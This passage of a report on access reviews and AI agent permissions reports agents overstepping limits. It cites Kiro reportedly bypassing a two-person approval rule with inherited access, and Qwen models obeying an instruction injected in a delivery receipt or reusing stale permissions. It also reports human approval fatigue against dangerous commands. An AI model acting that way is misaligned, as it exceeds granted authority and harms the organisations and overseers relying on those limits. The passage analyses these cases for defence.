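A campaign therefore produces a record as well as any revocations, and it produces the record even if reviewers approve everything without looking, which practitioners call rubber-stamping. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, warns that careless reviews can create a false sense of security. Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions doesn't necessarily help. One specialist interviewed by Baumer and colleagues had required a note for each permission, and a reviewer got past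 the check by typing question marks in every box.

### How to score a review

The easiest measure of a review is the share of permissions it revokes, but this doesn't show whether the decisions were right. Baumer and colleagues compare the permissions people hold after a review with the ones they should hold. Every possible permission then falls into one of four groups:

| | Held after the review | Not held after the review |
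|---|---|---|
| Needed | K (kept correctly) | M (missing) |
| Not needed | E (excess) | U (absent correctly) |

They calculate three scores from these groups:

- The excess rate, E / (E + K), is the share of held permissions that nobody needs.
- The omission rate, M / (M + U), is the share of permissions not held that someone does need.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of K / (K + M) and U / (U + E). It is high only if people have most of what they need and little that they don't.

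Suppose a department needs 80 permissions and holds all of them, plus 80 it doesn't need. It neither holds nor needs another 232. The excess rate is 80/160, or 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of needed permissions it holds (80/80) and the share of unneeded permissions it doesn't hold (232/312), or 87.2%. If a reviewer revokes 60 of the excess permissions and eight of the needed ones, the excess rate falls to 20/92, or 21.7%, and balanced accuracy rises to 91.8%. A reviewer who revoked everything would leave no excess, but balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

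Balanced accuracy can understate the benefit of removing excess permissions in large companies. If there were 10,000 permissions that the department neither held nor needed, instead of 232, its score before the review would already be 99.6%. Revoking all 80 excess permissions could add only 0.4 points, while each needed permission revoked by mistake would subtract 0.6. The omission rate has a similar problem, because many irrelevant permissions make the mistakes look rare. A company would do better to report the share of excess permissions it revoked and the share of needed ones it revoked.

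All of these scores require a known correct answer for every permission. Real companies rarely have this, so studies of real campaigns have to rely on weaker evidence.

### A campaign with 71,464 decisions

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to check the permissions of 10,891 employees across 13 applications, an average of 84 decisions per reviewer.

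| Decision | Permissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoke | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Reviewers left almost four times as many permissions undecided as they revoked. The specialists Baumer and colleagues interviewed estimated, on average, that 22.8% of permissions were excessive. If that share applied at this company, it had about 16,300 excess permissions, and the 887 revocations would have removed 5.4% of them even if every revocation was correct.

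However, the specialists were estimating the excess in medium and large organizations generally, not at this company, where earlier quarterly reviews may already have removed much of it. If only 2% of the company's permissions were excessive, the 887 revocations could have removed up to 62% of the excess. A low revocation rate can therefore mean that reviewers were careless or that little excess was left.

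Groll and colleagues looked for direct evidence of mistakes by using reviewers' decisions to check one another:

1. They trained a separate model on each reviewer's decisions. From details such as an employee's job and the permission in question, it predicts what that reviewer would decide.
2. For each approval, the models of all the other reviewers vote on whether to keep the permission.
3. A vote counts for more if the reviewer behind the model has decided many similar cases.
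4. The program flags the approval if less than 60% of the weighted vote is for keeping the permission.

Without the weights, the models voted to keep almost every permission, because nearly all the decisions they were trained on were approvals. Many models also voted on departments and applications that their reviewers had never dealt with. Suppose one model votes to revoke a permission with a weight of 0.9, while two vote to keep it with weights of 0.8 and 0.1. In a simple count, 67% of the votes are for keeping it. With the weights, the share is 0.9/1.8, or 50%, and the program flags the approval.

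The researchers tried this on one large application with 34,744 approvals. The program flagged 33, and the researchers and experts from the two companies in the study confirmed that 30 were mistakes. In one case, two employees had left the company the previous month. Their manager knew and revoked some of their permissions, but a system administrator who didn't know approved four others. Other mistakes apparently came from haste or pressing the wrong button.

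The result shows that the flags were usually right, but it doesn't show how many bad approvals the program missed. The program flagged only about one approval in 1,000, partly because the researchers chose a strict setting to keep the experts' work manageable. The experts also knew the program had flagged these cases, which may have made them more likely to agree. If every reviewer approves a permission that nobody needs, the models will learn to approve it too, just as role mining preserves an excess permission that everyone holds. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Nexis, a company that sells access-review software.

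### A trial with known answers

Baumer and colleagues avoided the missing-answers problem by inventing a marketing department. They recruited 102 participants through a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, and asked each to review 160 permissions as the department's head. Half of the permissions were excessive. The numbers are the same as in the scoring example, with another 232 permissions that nobody held or needed.

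Participants also received a one-page description of each team's work. It explained, for instance, that designers need Photoshop and that the trainee had moved from graphic design to social media. A careful reader could work out the right answer for every permission.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the review software. For every permission, one version preselected "approve", one preselected "reject", and one preselected neither. The numbers of revoked permissions below are calculated from the published averages.

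| Choice selected at the start | Excess permissions revoked (of 80) | Needed permissions revoked (of 80) | Excess rate afterwards | Balanced accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 8 | 21.0% | 91.9% | 26 minutes |
| Approve | 59 | 7 | 20.8% | 92.3% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 64 | 13 | 22.9% | 89.4% | 21 minutes |

Across all three groups, the excess rate fell from 50% to 21.6%, which is a large improvement. But participants also revoked, on average, about nine of the 80 permissions that employees needed, or 12%. The published omission rate of 2.9% makes this problem look small.

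Starting with "reject" led participants to revoke more permissions, but it didn't improve their decisions. They revoked about five more excess permissions and about five more needed ones than the group with no starting choice. Half of the permissions were excessive, so picking the extra ones to revoke at random would have worked about as well. The "reject" group's excess rate is slightly higher despite the extra revocations because the rate is an average of individual results, and the group included two of the three participants who failed to improve on the original permissions.

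Gupta suggests using AI to recommend decisions to reviewers, but better recommendations would probably help only somewhat. Baumer and colleagues estimated the effect of perfect advice by combining the decisions for which the choice selected by the software happened to be right. Even then, 17.8% of the remaining permissions were excessive, compared with 23.8% when the selected choice was always wrong. Participants therefore didn't simply accept whatever the software suggested.

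Six participants finished their reviews in six minutes or less, and their average balanced accuracy was 77.1%, lower than if they had left every permission alone. Otherwise, time had no clear relationship with quality. Participants' ratings of their own performance were a better guide, correlating with balanced accuracy at about 0.6. A company could ask its reviewers how well they think they did and have someone recheck the doubtful cases.

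Two of the four authors worked at Nexis, and the trial used its software. The main result is not especially favorable to the product, since changing the starting choice saved time but did not improve the decisions.

### Why real reviewers do worse

The participants had several advantages over a busy manager, including the page that contained the answers. They also faced no consequences. In a company, a manager who revokes a needed permission will soon hear from the employee who can't work. But if the manager approves an excess permission, nobody may ever notice, and everyone who approved it in earlier reviews shares the blame. Even without this pressure to approve, participants with no starting choice kept 57.8% of the permissions when they should have kept 50%.

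The trial's high share of excess permissions also made the task easier. Suppose a reviewer with the trial's average error rates checks 1,000 permissions, of which 228 are excessive. The reviewer would correctly revoke about 174 and mistakenly revoke about 89 of the other 772. About one in three revocations would remove a permission an employee needs, compared with about one in eight in the trial. A manager who expects that many complaints has good reason to approve doubtful cases, which could explain part of the low revocation rate in the European company.

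This also limits what a company can achieve by telling reviewers to be stricter. Unless reviewers get better at distinguishing needed permissions from excess ones, the additional revocations will include many mistakes.

### Better information for reviewers

Showing reviewers what they need to know can make their decisions more accurate. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To authorize or not authorize*, interviewed IT professionals about how they review access and found that reviewers have to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and how those rights have changed. Reviewers' difficulties included the number of permissions, the permissions' technical complexity and unusual cases that don't fit the rules.

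The three researchers then designed an interface called AuthzMap around this information. In a study with 340 participants, reviews were more efficient with AuthzMap than with two commercial systems in five of seven scenarios. That helps a manager who has dozens of decisions to make, but it doesn't show how much excess access a company would remove.

Groll describes a later experiment by Puchta and colleagues, who ran access reviews in two real organizations with and without added data from elsewhere in the company. Reviewers given the extra data revoked significantly more permissions. That is encouraging, but the "reject" group in Baumer and colleagues' trial also revoked more without making better decisions. To show an improvement, Puchta and colleagues would also need to count how many of the extra revocations the companies later had to reverse.

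Reviewers may also not understand what a technical policy allows. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes a cloud policy's effects in a more readable form. The tool computes an exact pattern that matches everything the policy allows, uses a language model to simplify it, and measures how closely the two versions agree. If the match is too poor, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

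The study tested the tool on 41 people, including graduate students and software engineers. One task used a policy with several narrow rules and one broad rule that opened every storage folder. The other compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access, so the correct answer was that nothing had changed.

| Question | Correct from the policy's code | Correct from the summary |
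|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow access to? | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name something it allows outside the reports folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| What access did the change add? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| What access did the change remove? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

Everyone answered the same questions first with the code and then with the summary, so practice may explain some of the gain. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised scores to between 70% and 80% on the three questions with statistically significant improvement. The summaries probably helped, but two tasks are too few to show how much they would help with ordinary policies.

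Language models that read the policy unaided did less well. The reasoning models in the study correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a request 59% to 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best was Grok 3, an early 2025 model, so current models may do much better.

A manager who learns from a clear summary that a policy grants access to every storage folder still has to know which folders the employee uses.

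### Who knows what an agent needs?

An employee's manager is an obvious person to ask about their access, but an agent may have no equivalent. The engineer who set it up may have moved to another team, and the people who use it every day may never have seen its permissions. Whoever is responsible for the agent may also prefer to leave its access alone, since revoking a permission it needs could stop it from working.

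An agent with a narrow job is easier to review, however, because a company can write down what the agent needs, much as Baumer and colleagues did for their invented department. The manufacturer could list the invoice agent's seven necessary operations on a page, with a reason for each. A reviewer could then check the agent's original 12 operations against the list in a few minutes.

The company can also test a revocation before making it by removing the permission from a copy of the agent, running the copy on past invoices, and checking whether the results are still right. Managers can't do this with employees. If the test includes rare cases, it would supply some of the correct answers that real access reviews lack. Reviews may therefore work better for narrow agents than for people, but none of the experiments described above asked reviewers to judge an agent's permissions.

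The advantage is much smaller for a general-purpose agent, where reviewers might do better to check only the role that serves as its ceiling.

Even a perfect review of the permission list would leave the invoice agent able to trigger payments through its tickets. To catch this, the reviewer also needs to see what other programs do with the agent's output.

### Usage data in an agent's review

Usage logs can help a reviewer, but they miss permissions needed only for rare tasks and include ones the agent used unnecessarily. For each permission in the logs, the reviewer therefore has to find out which task the agent used it for and whether the agent could have finished that task without it.

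AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends combining usage data with human judgment. Automated tools scan for unused permissions and unexpected access, and staff deal with the findings every week. Staff also formally review permissions, more often for agents that can change production data than for read-only agents. They decide what can't be determined from the logs, such as whether an agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work.

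AWS also recommends immediate alerts when someone changes an agent's permissions, since its access can grow between reviews. Combining reviews with alerts is sensible, but AWS's guidance gives no measurements of how many excess permissions this approach removes or how often reviewers revoke something an agent needs.

### What people do with approval prompts

Approval prompts offer the closest evidence of how people supervise an agent's access. A prompt covers one action, while an access review covers a permission the agent may use repeatedly. In both, a person makes many similar decisions, most of which are probably harmless to approve.

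People approve nearly all of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its prompts. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97%. The two figures may cover different users or periods, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people have become less careful.

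A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are safe, approving 97% could be right, and the same is true of the 93.9% approval rate in the European company's campaign. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to include some requests they know should be refused.

The blog Hyrax reports that people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, in a test Anthropic ran. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session.

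Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it was making the classifier the default in place of manual approval for many users. Still, one would expect the decline over a session if people get tired of prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The average reviewer in the European company had 84 decisions to make, well past the point where people in Anthropic's test were missing about 95% of dangerous commands. An access review gives people more time and doesn't interrupt other work, so the decline may be less steep.

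Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, even though they approve almost every individual prompt. It attributes the difference to developers reading plans carefully but approving prompts by reflex. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, because a user may just prefer another way to write the program. But a plan shows what a set of actions is for, which an isolated command often doesn't.

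Baumer and colleagues recommend grouping related decisions in access reviews, so that a manager can revoke all of a former employee's permissions at once. Similarly, a reviewer could decide whether the invoice agent should have any role in building software, instead of separately approving an account, a token and the right to start a job. The reviewer would have fewer decisions to make, and an obvious mistake would be easier to notice. But each group has to be narrow enough that approving it doesn't also approve unnecessary permissions.

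### Reviews before deployment

The best time to review an agent's permissions is before it starts work, when nobody depends on it yet. In a survey described in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026), only 43% of 327 IT and security decision-makers said they had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools. All of them were responsible for managing Microsoft 365 at US or UK organizations with at least 500 employees.

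The same survey found that 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, while 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it. Most (91%) were confident they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, but a company can know what an agent can access without having decided what it should access. In that case, a reviewer has nothing to compare the agent's permissions with.

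The survey came from Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 and would benefit if companies reviewed permissions more often. Another vendor, ShareGate, got a similar result in its own survey. HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 86% of ShareGate's respondents had cleaned up some content before deploying AI, but only about half had reviewed content and permissions across the whole organization. Both surveys depend on what respondents count as a full review, and neither measured how many excess permissions the reviews removed.

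In Syskit's survey, 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) adds that 99% had turned on audit logging but only 27% actively reviewed the logs with alerts. Most of these companies would therefore have to gather the evidence for a review before anyone could make decisions. For a new agent, they could produce the list of permissions during setup and give it to the reviewer with a description of the agent's job.

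## How does an agent's authority grow after deployment?

An agent's excess authority can grow for months after deployment, even if nobody changes its permissions. It grows when the agent becomes able to bring about more, and also when its task starts to require less authority.

### Four ways that excess authority grows

- Someone gives the agent a new permission.
- The agent keeps a permission after it stops needing it.
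- A permission comes to cover more because a tool, a program or the data behind it has changed.
- The company gives the agent a different job but leaves its old permissions in place.

Suppose the manufacturer launches its invoice agent with only the seven operations it needs, and has stopped the payments program from acting on the agent's tickets. The next nine months might go like this:

| Month | Change | Footprint | Reach | Needed | Excess reach |
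|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts work | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | A clerk goes on leave, and the agent takes over sending mail and editing suppliers' contact details | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | The clerk returns, but the agent keeps both rights | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | An update lets the payments program act on three kinds of request in the agent's tickets | 9 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | The agent moves to answering suppliers' questions, which takes four operations | 9 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

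The permission list changes only in month 2, when the agent has a good reason for the new rights. An alert for permission changes, which AWS recommends, would go off that month but not afterward, while the excess reach rose from zero to eight.

Some growth wouldn't appear in this table. If the personnel department started sending salary lists to the invoice mailbox, the agent could read them, but reading mail would still count as one operation. Similarly, an agent with the wildcard permission `s3:*` gets every new storage operation that Amazon adds, without anyone at the company deciding to grant it.

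Saved approvals can also come to cover more than the user intended. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents and found that four store a user's approval as a rule that can cover later actions. OpenCode's rule covers only the exact command the user approved, while Goose's covers any use of the same tool. Even the narrower rule can go out of date. If a user approves the command that runs a project's tests, the approval may still apply after someone rewrites the tests.

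### Why employees keep old permissions

Access specialists use the term "privilege creep" for the buildup of permissions that people no longer need. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes it to permissions being easier to grant than to revoke, especially as people's responsibilities change. Accounts used by programs have the same problem. The paper gives the example of a breach at Microsoft that became so serious because an old test account had accumulated elevated privileges.

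Kern, Baumer and colleagues, in *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, interviewed access specialists at a bank, a pharmaceutical company, an insurer, a retailer and a software company, along with two consultants who had worked on projects for about 60 companies. One specialist said that employees who change departments often keep doing some of their old work for a while, so the company leaves their old permissions in place and removes them only after a transition period. If nobody remembers to remove them, the employee keeps them, like Ben, the accounts clerk who could still start build jobs because he had once worked in IT.

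All the companies prioritized keeping people working, and when in doubt, their access teams often preferred to leave an excess permission in place than to stop someone from doing their job. The specialists could retire an obsolete permission fairly easily, but they were reluctant to change complicated roles because of the effort and the risk of mistakes. According to the consultants, companies rarely clean up permissions on their own initiative, and many never do.

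Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, writes that access policies get worse because people make bad changes to them, employees' duties change while the rules stay the same, and administrators grant new permissions too freely. All three could affect agents. When an employee changes roles, the personnel records show it, and the companies interviewed used such records to assign basic permissions automatically. An agent that gets a new job may have no equivalent record, in which case nothing would prompt anyone to reconsider its access.

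But an agent doesn't need a transition period. The manufacturer could leave one copy of its agent matching invoices and set up another to answer suppliers' questions, each with its own permissions. Because it can copy an agent but not an employee, it can avoid the overlap that causes much of the creep among people.

### What the records of one company show

Kern and colleagues also cleaned up the access records of a large financial company with 7,344 users and 662 applications. Of its 2,385 business roles, 590 (25%) had no members or no permissions. This number surprised the researchers, but the company confirmed it. About 31% of users' 3.7 million permissions were redundant, meaning the user also had the same permission by another route.

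The cleanup reduced the redundant share of assignments to 25.8%. The total number of assignments and the number of redundant ones both fell by 254,084, so employees could still do everything they could before. Removing duplicates is still worthwhile, because an administrator who revokes one copy of a permission may not notice the other. But the researchers had no usage logs and couldn't ask the people who knew the work, so they had little basis for finding permissions that nobody needed.

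The empty roles and duplicates built up over years of changes, but a single snapshot doesn't show how fast. Kern and colleagues expected regular maintenance to keep the quality steady after the first improvement, but they reported only two rounds of cleanup.

Sanders and Yue's log of cloud users gives a better idea of the pace. Suppose their company had granted a permission for each action when a user first needed it and had never removed any. After 16 months, the average active user would have had 168 permissions but used only 63 of them in the last month. Some of the other 105 would have been useful again later, but the figures still suggest that unused permissions, even ones granted for good reasons, can soon outnumber those in current use.

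### Measuring exposure step by step

Permissions can also outlast their use within a single task. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure this by comparing A(t), the set of permissions an agent could use at step t, with P(t), the smallest set that step needs, across the task's T steps.

- **Capability-step exposure** is the sum of |A(t) \ P(t)| over all T steps. It adds one for every unneeded permission at every step.
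- **Stale exposure** is the part of this sum that comes from permissions the agent needed earlier in the task but will not need again. It is the direct measure of privilege creep.
- **Residual privilege debt** is |A(T+1)|, the number of permissions the agent still has after the task ends.

Suppose the invoice agent handles an invoice in four steps, each of which needs one permission: it reads the invoice, looks up the order, reads the delivery note and drafts the payment. Each step's column shows how many permissions the agent has but doesn't need during that step.

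| How the agent gets permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Exposure | Stale exposure | Residual debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 operations of its original footprint | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 44 | 6 | 12 |
| The task's four permissions from the start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Each permission when needed, with none removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the current step's permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

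Granting each permission only when the agent needs it halves the exposure compared with granting all four at the start. But the stale exposure is 6 either way, because by step 4 the agent can still read the invoice, the order and the delivery note. Granting access just in time therefore doesn't reduce privilege creep if the company never revokes it.

Yu and colleagues applied these measures to 12 workflows that they had written for storage, communication and cloud operations. The table gives averages.

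| How the agent gets permissions | Exposure | Stale exposure | Residual debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available in that area of work | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| The task's permissions from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission when needed, with none removed | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Only the current step's permission | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test used a program, not a language model, to replay fixed lists of steps, each needing one permission that no later step used. A workflow with n steps therefore has an exposure of n(n − 1) if the agent gets every permission at the start, and half that if it gets permissions as it goes. The workflows had four to seven steps, and the reported averages match an equal number of each length: (12 + 20 + 30 + 42) / 4 = 26. The results for the task's own permissions therefore follow from the workflow lengths and don't show how agents behave. The zero in the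 last row also follows from the setup, because the researchers told the program exactly which permission each step needed. A company would have to infer this, and language models still make mistakes when they try.

Stale exposure grows roughly with the square of a task's length, so a 20-step task of this kind would have a stale exposure of 190, compared with 6 for the four-step task. Real tasks often use the same permission several times, which would lower the figure.

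In a separate test, the small model Qwen2 7B handled a simulated mail task in which it read a message, drafted a reply, sent it and archived the original. After the reply was sent, the model received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outside address. It tried to do so in all 12 runs, succeeding in the nine where it still had permission to send and failing in the three where the permission had expired after the first message. It completed the assigned work every time. Repeated runs gave identical outcomes, so they amount to one clear example.

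### Removing a permission when a subtask ends

Permissions for single steps are hard to get right, but a company can end a permission when a larger piece of work is finished. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a program that stands between a coding agent and its tools. Someone first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end a temporary grant. In the paper's example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

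1. The agent starts with access to one source file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It discovers that it also has to change a second file and asks for access. PORTICO finds that the contract allows this.
3. PORTICO gives the agent temporary tokens for reading and changing the second file.
4. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
5. PORTICO cancels the tokens. If the agent tries to use one again, PORTICO refuses.

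The agent can't decide for itself that a grant should continue. PORTICO relies on events it can verify, such as the result of a test it launched, a change of phase in the software that manages the work, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the agent merely writes that it has finished a subtask, PORTICO ignores the statement. Canceling a token limits further use of a file but doesn't erase what the agent has already read.

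Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never removed them. Both versions completed all ten tasks. PORTICO then blocked all ten attempts to reread a file, while the other version allowed them all. This mostly confirms that the program works as designed. In six further cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B was told to reuse an old permission, for example to change a file or contact an outside server. The forbidden action went through in all six cases without revocation and in none with PORTICO.

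Revocation sometimes blocked legitimate work. Qwen3-Coder completed all 14 tasks from real open-source projects with or without it. But in supplementary runs of 42 combinations of task and model, agents completed all 42 without revocation and only 31 with it. In the failures, the contract ended a grant too early or provided no way to renew it, or the agent didn't ask for a new one.

The manufacturer could use the same idea more easily because its agent's work has a natural end. Once the payment system records a draft, the agent no longer needs that order or delivery note. If the manager sends the draft back, the payment system can restore access to both records. The manufacturer should rely on the payment system's record, not a message from the agent, to determine when the invoice is done.

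### Overextended authority in real incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, allowing more than one kind per incident. In 44 incidents (6.3%), authority delegated for one purpose extended to other activities. A separate failure, agents exceeding their instructions during a single task, was much more common.

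The researchers define agents broadly, so the 44 incidents include chatbots and voice assistants. In one clear example of access outlasting the reason for it, Microsoft Copilot continued to return content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Copies stored while the repositories were public remained available through the assistant, so changing permissions on the originals did not fix the problem.

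Wang and colleagues also include the disruption at Amazon. They write that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to production systems. If this account is right, Kiro had too much authority from the start of the job, so the case is more an example of reusing a person's access for an agent than of permissions building up slowly.

In 28 of the 44 incidents (64%), the agent did much of the work on its own, and in the other 16 a person took part at each stage. Across all 695 incidents, agents worked largely on their own in only 35%. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the databases contain only failures that someone made public. The databases probably miss most privilege creep, since a permission that an agent keeps but never uses doesn't cause an incident.

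### What a company could track over months

No published study appears to have tracked how the permissions and reach of a company's agents changed over months. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that keep memories, credentials and other records between sessions. It found more work on how agents accumulate and retrieve these records than on how to control them or give them up.

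The raw material for a field study should exist. According to Microsoft (2026), organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in its management product, Agent 365, since it launched in May 2026. That number shows how many agents there are to track, but not whether their authority is growing. A company could start with four measures of its own:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
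|---|---|---|
| Current reach compared with an approved list | New routes to an operation, including through other programs | Credentials and connections that nobody has found |
| Days since the agent last used each permission | Permissions left over from old work | Permissions that the agent uses but doesn't need |
| Agents without a current owner | Agents whose needs nobody is checking | Owners who don't know what their agent does |
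| Changes to tools and to programs that act on the agent's output | Permissions that have come to cover more | New data behind an unchanged tool |

For the first measure, the company should compare the operations themselves as well as their total number. If the invoice agent lost the right to open tickets and gained the right to edit bank details, the total could stay the same. For the last measure, the company should compare each tool server's code as well as the description the agent sees, since a developer can change what a tool does without changing its name.

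A company can also account for how long an excess lasts. Yu and colleagues define a version of their measure that multiplies each unneeded permission by the time the agent has it and by a weight for how dangerous it is. If every operation has a weight of one, the invoice agent in the nine-month example has an excess of two for three months and then five for three months, which gives 2 × 3 + 5 × 3 = 21 operation-months. Removing the two leftover rights in month 3 would have cut this to 9. Blocking the payments program's update in month 6 would have cut it only to 12, even though the update added more operations. A higher weight for releasing payments would increase the update's share of the total.

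Microsoft's identity service, Entra, now has a preview feature called dynamic permissions that helps with part of this work. Nair (2026), in *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access*, explains that an agent receives access for an approved task only for as long as it needs, instead of automatically inheriting all the access of the employee it assists. The company can reduce or remove that access when the task changes or ends. Administrators can also look for agents that have more permissions than they need in connected business applications. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, adds that the preview includes separation-of-duties rules, which a company can use to prevent the same agent from, for example, both drafting and approving payments.

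Access that ends with the task would have removed the invoice agent's leftover rights in month 3 and most of its old permissions in month 9. It would not have dealt with the payments program in month 6, because the agent was still matching invoices and needed to open tickets. The feature was still in preview in November 2026, so there has been little time to measure how much excess access it removes in practice.

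Agents without an owner are a more basic problem. After an earlier preview of its agent identities, Microsoft reported that few organizations understood how many agents they had, and warned that uncontrolled growth could lead to excessive permissions and orphaned accounts. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a default policy for inactive agents. Such a policy can help with agents that nobody uses anymore, but it is less likely to catch an agent that still runs every night after its owner has left the company, and that agent's permissions are more likely to cause harm.

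## What does cutting an agent's permissions cost?

Removing permissions that an agent needs can stop its work, make it more expensive to run, or lead staff to give it far more access than it had before. Removing unneeded permissions causes few problems, but a company often can't tell in advance which ones the agent needs.

### The case for broad grants

Companies use agents largely because nobody has to spell out each step. Surapani and colleagues note that this flexibility tempts developers to give an agent many tools and credentials at the start. Suppose a nightly report fails and a company asks an agent to find out why and fix it. The cause could be a full disk, an expired password or a renamed database column, and fixing each one takes different permissions. If the agent has only the permissions for the most likely cause, it can't fix the report when the cause is something else.

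Employees' needs are hard to predict too, and often nobody knows what information an employee needs until she needs it. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009) describes research by Eric Johnson of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, in which a group of 3,000 people made 1,000 role changes in three months.

An agent that lacks a permission can ask for it, but each request interrupts someone, and people who get too many requests look for ways to stop them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users turn on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Tight permissions can therefore lead to an agent with no limits. Silverlock points out that administrators may also grant too much to avoid support tickets.

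Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on a model to review them. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

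The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who wrote them didn't reliably save time once setup time was counted. They also stopped fewer of the unwanted actions than either other group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually approved the action when prompted. About 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead, nearly all with a person's approval.

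Broad permissions are harder to justify for agents than for employees in one respect. Noyan argues that companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could change a person's permissions for every task, but an agent receives its task as text, so a program can read it and work out which permissions to grant. This would remove much of the administrative work, although such programs still leave out permissions that tasks need.

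### Twelve coding agents under stricter policies

The best measurements of what restrictions cost come from Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*. They tested 12 models, each with its own agent software, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This benchmark has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as building a program or setting up a server. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three levels:

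| Level | Administrator rights | Network | Files the agent can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Any address | All |
| Ordinary user | No | Any address | Those open to an ordinary user |
| Strict | No, with further safeguards against regaining them | 205 approved domains | Its workspace and a few temporary folders |

The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so an agent discovered a limit only when an operation failed. Every agent did worse and cost more at the strict level than at the open one.

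| Model | Success, open | Success, ordinary user | Success, strict | Change in cost, open to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
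| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |

The 12 agents' average success rate fell from 73.7% to 59.4%, and 12.3 of those 14.3 points were lost as soon as the agents lost administrator rights. The network and file limits seem to reduce success much less, but they partly overlap with the loss of administrator rights. An ordinary user already can't install software in the system's own folders, so making those folders read-only changes little.

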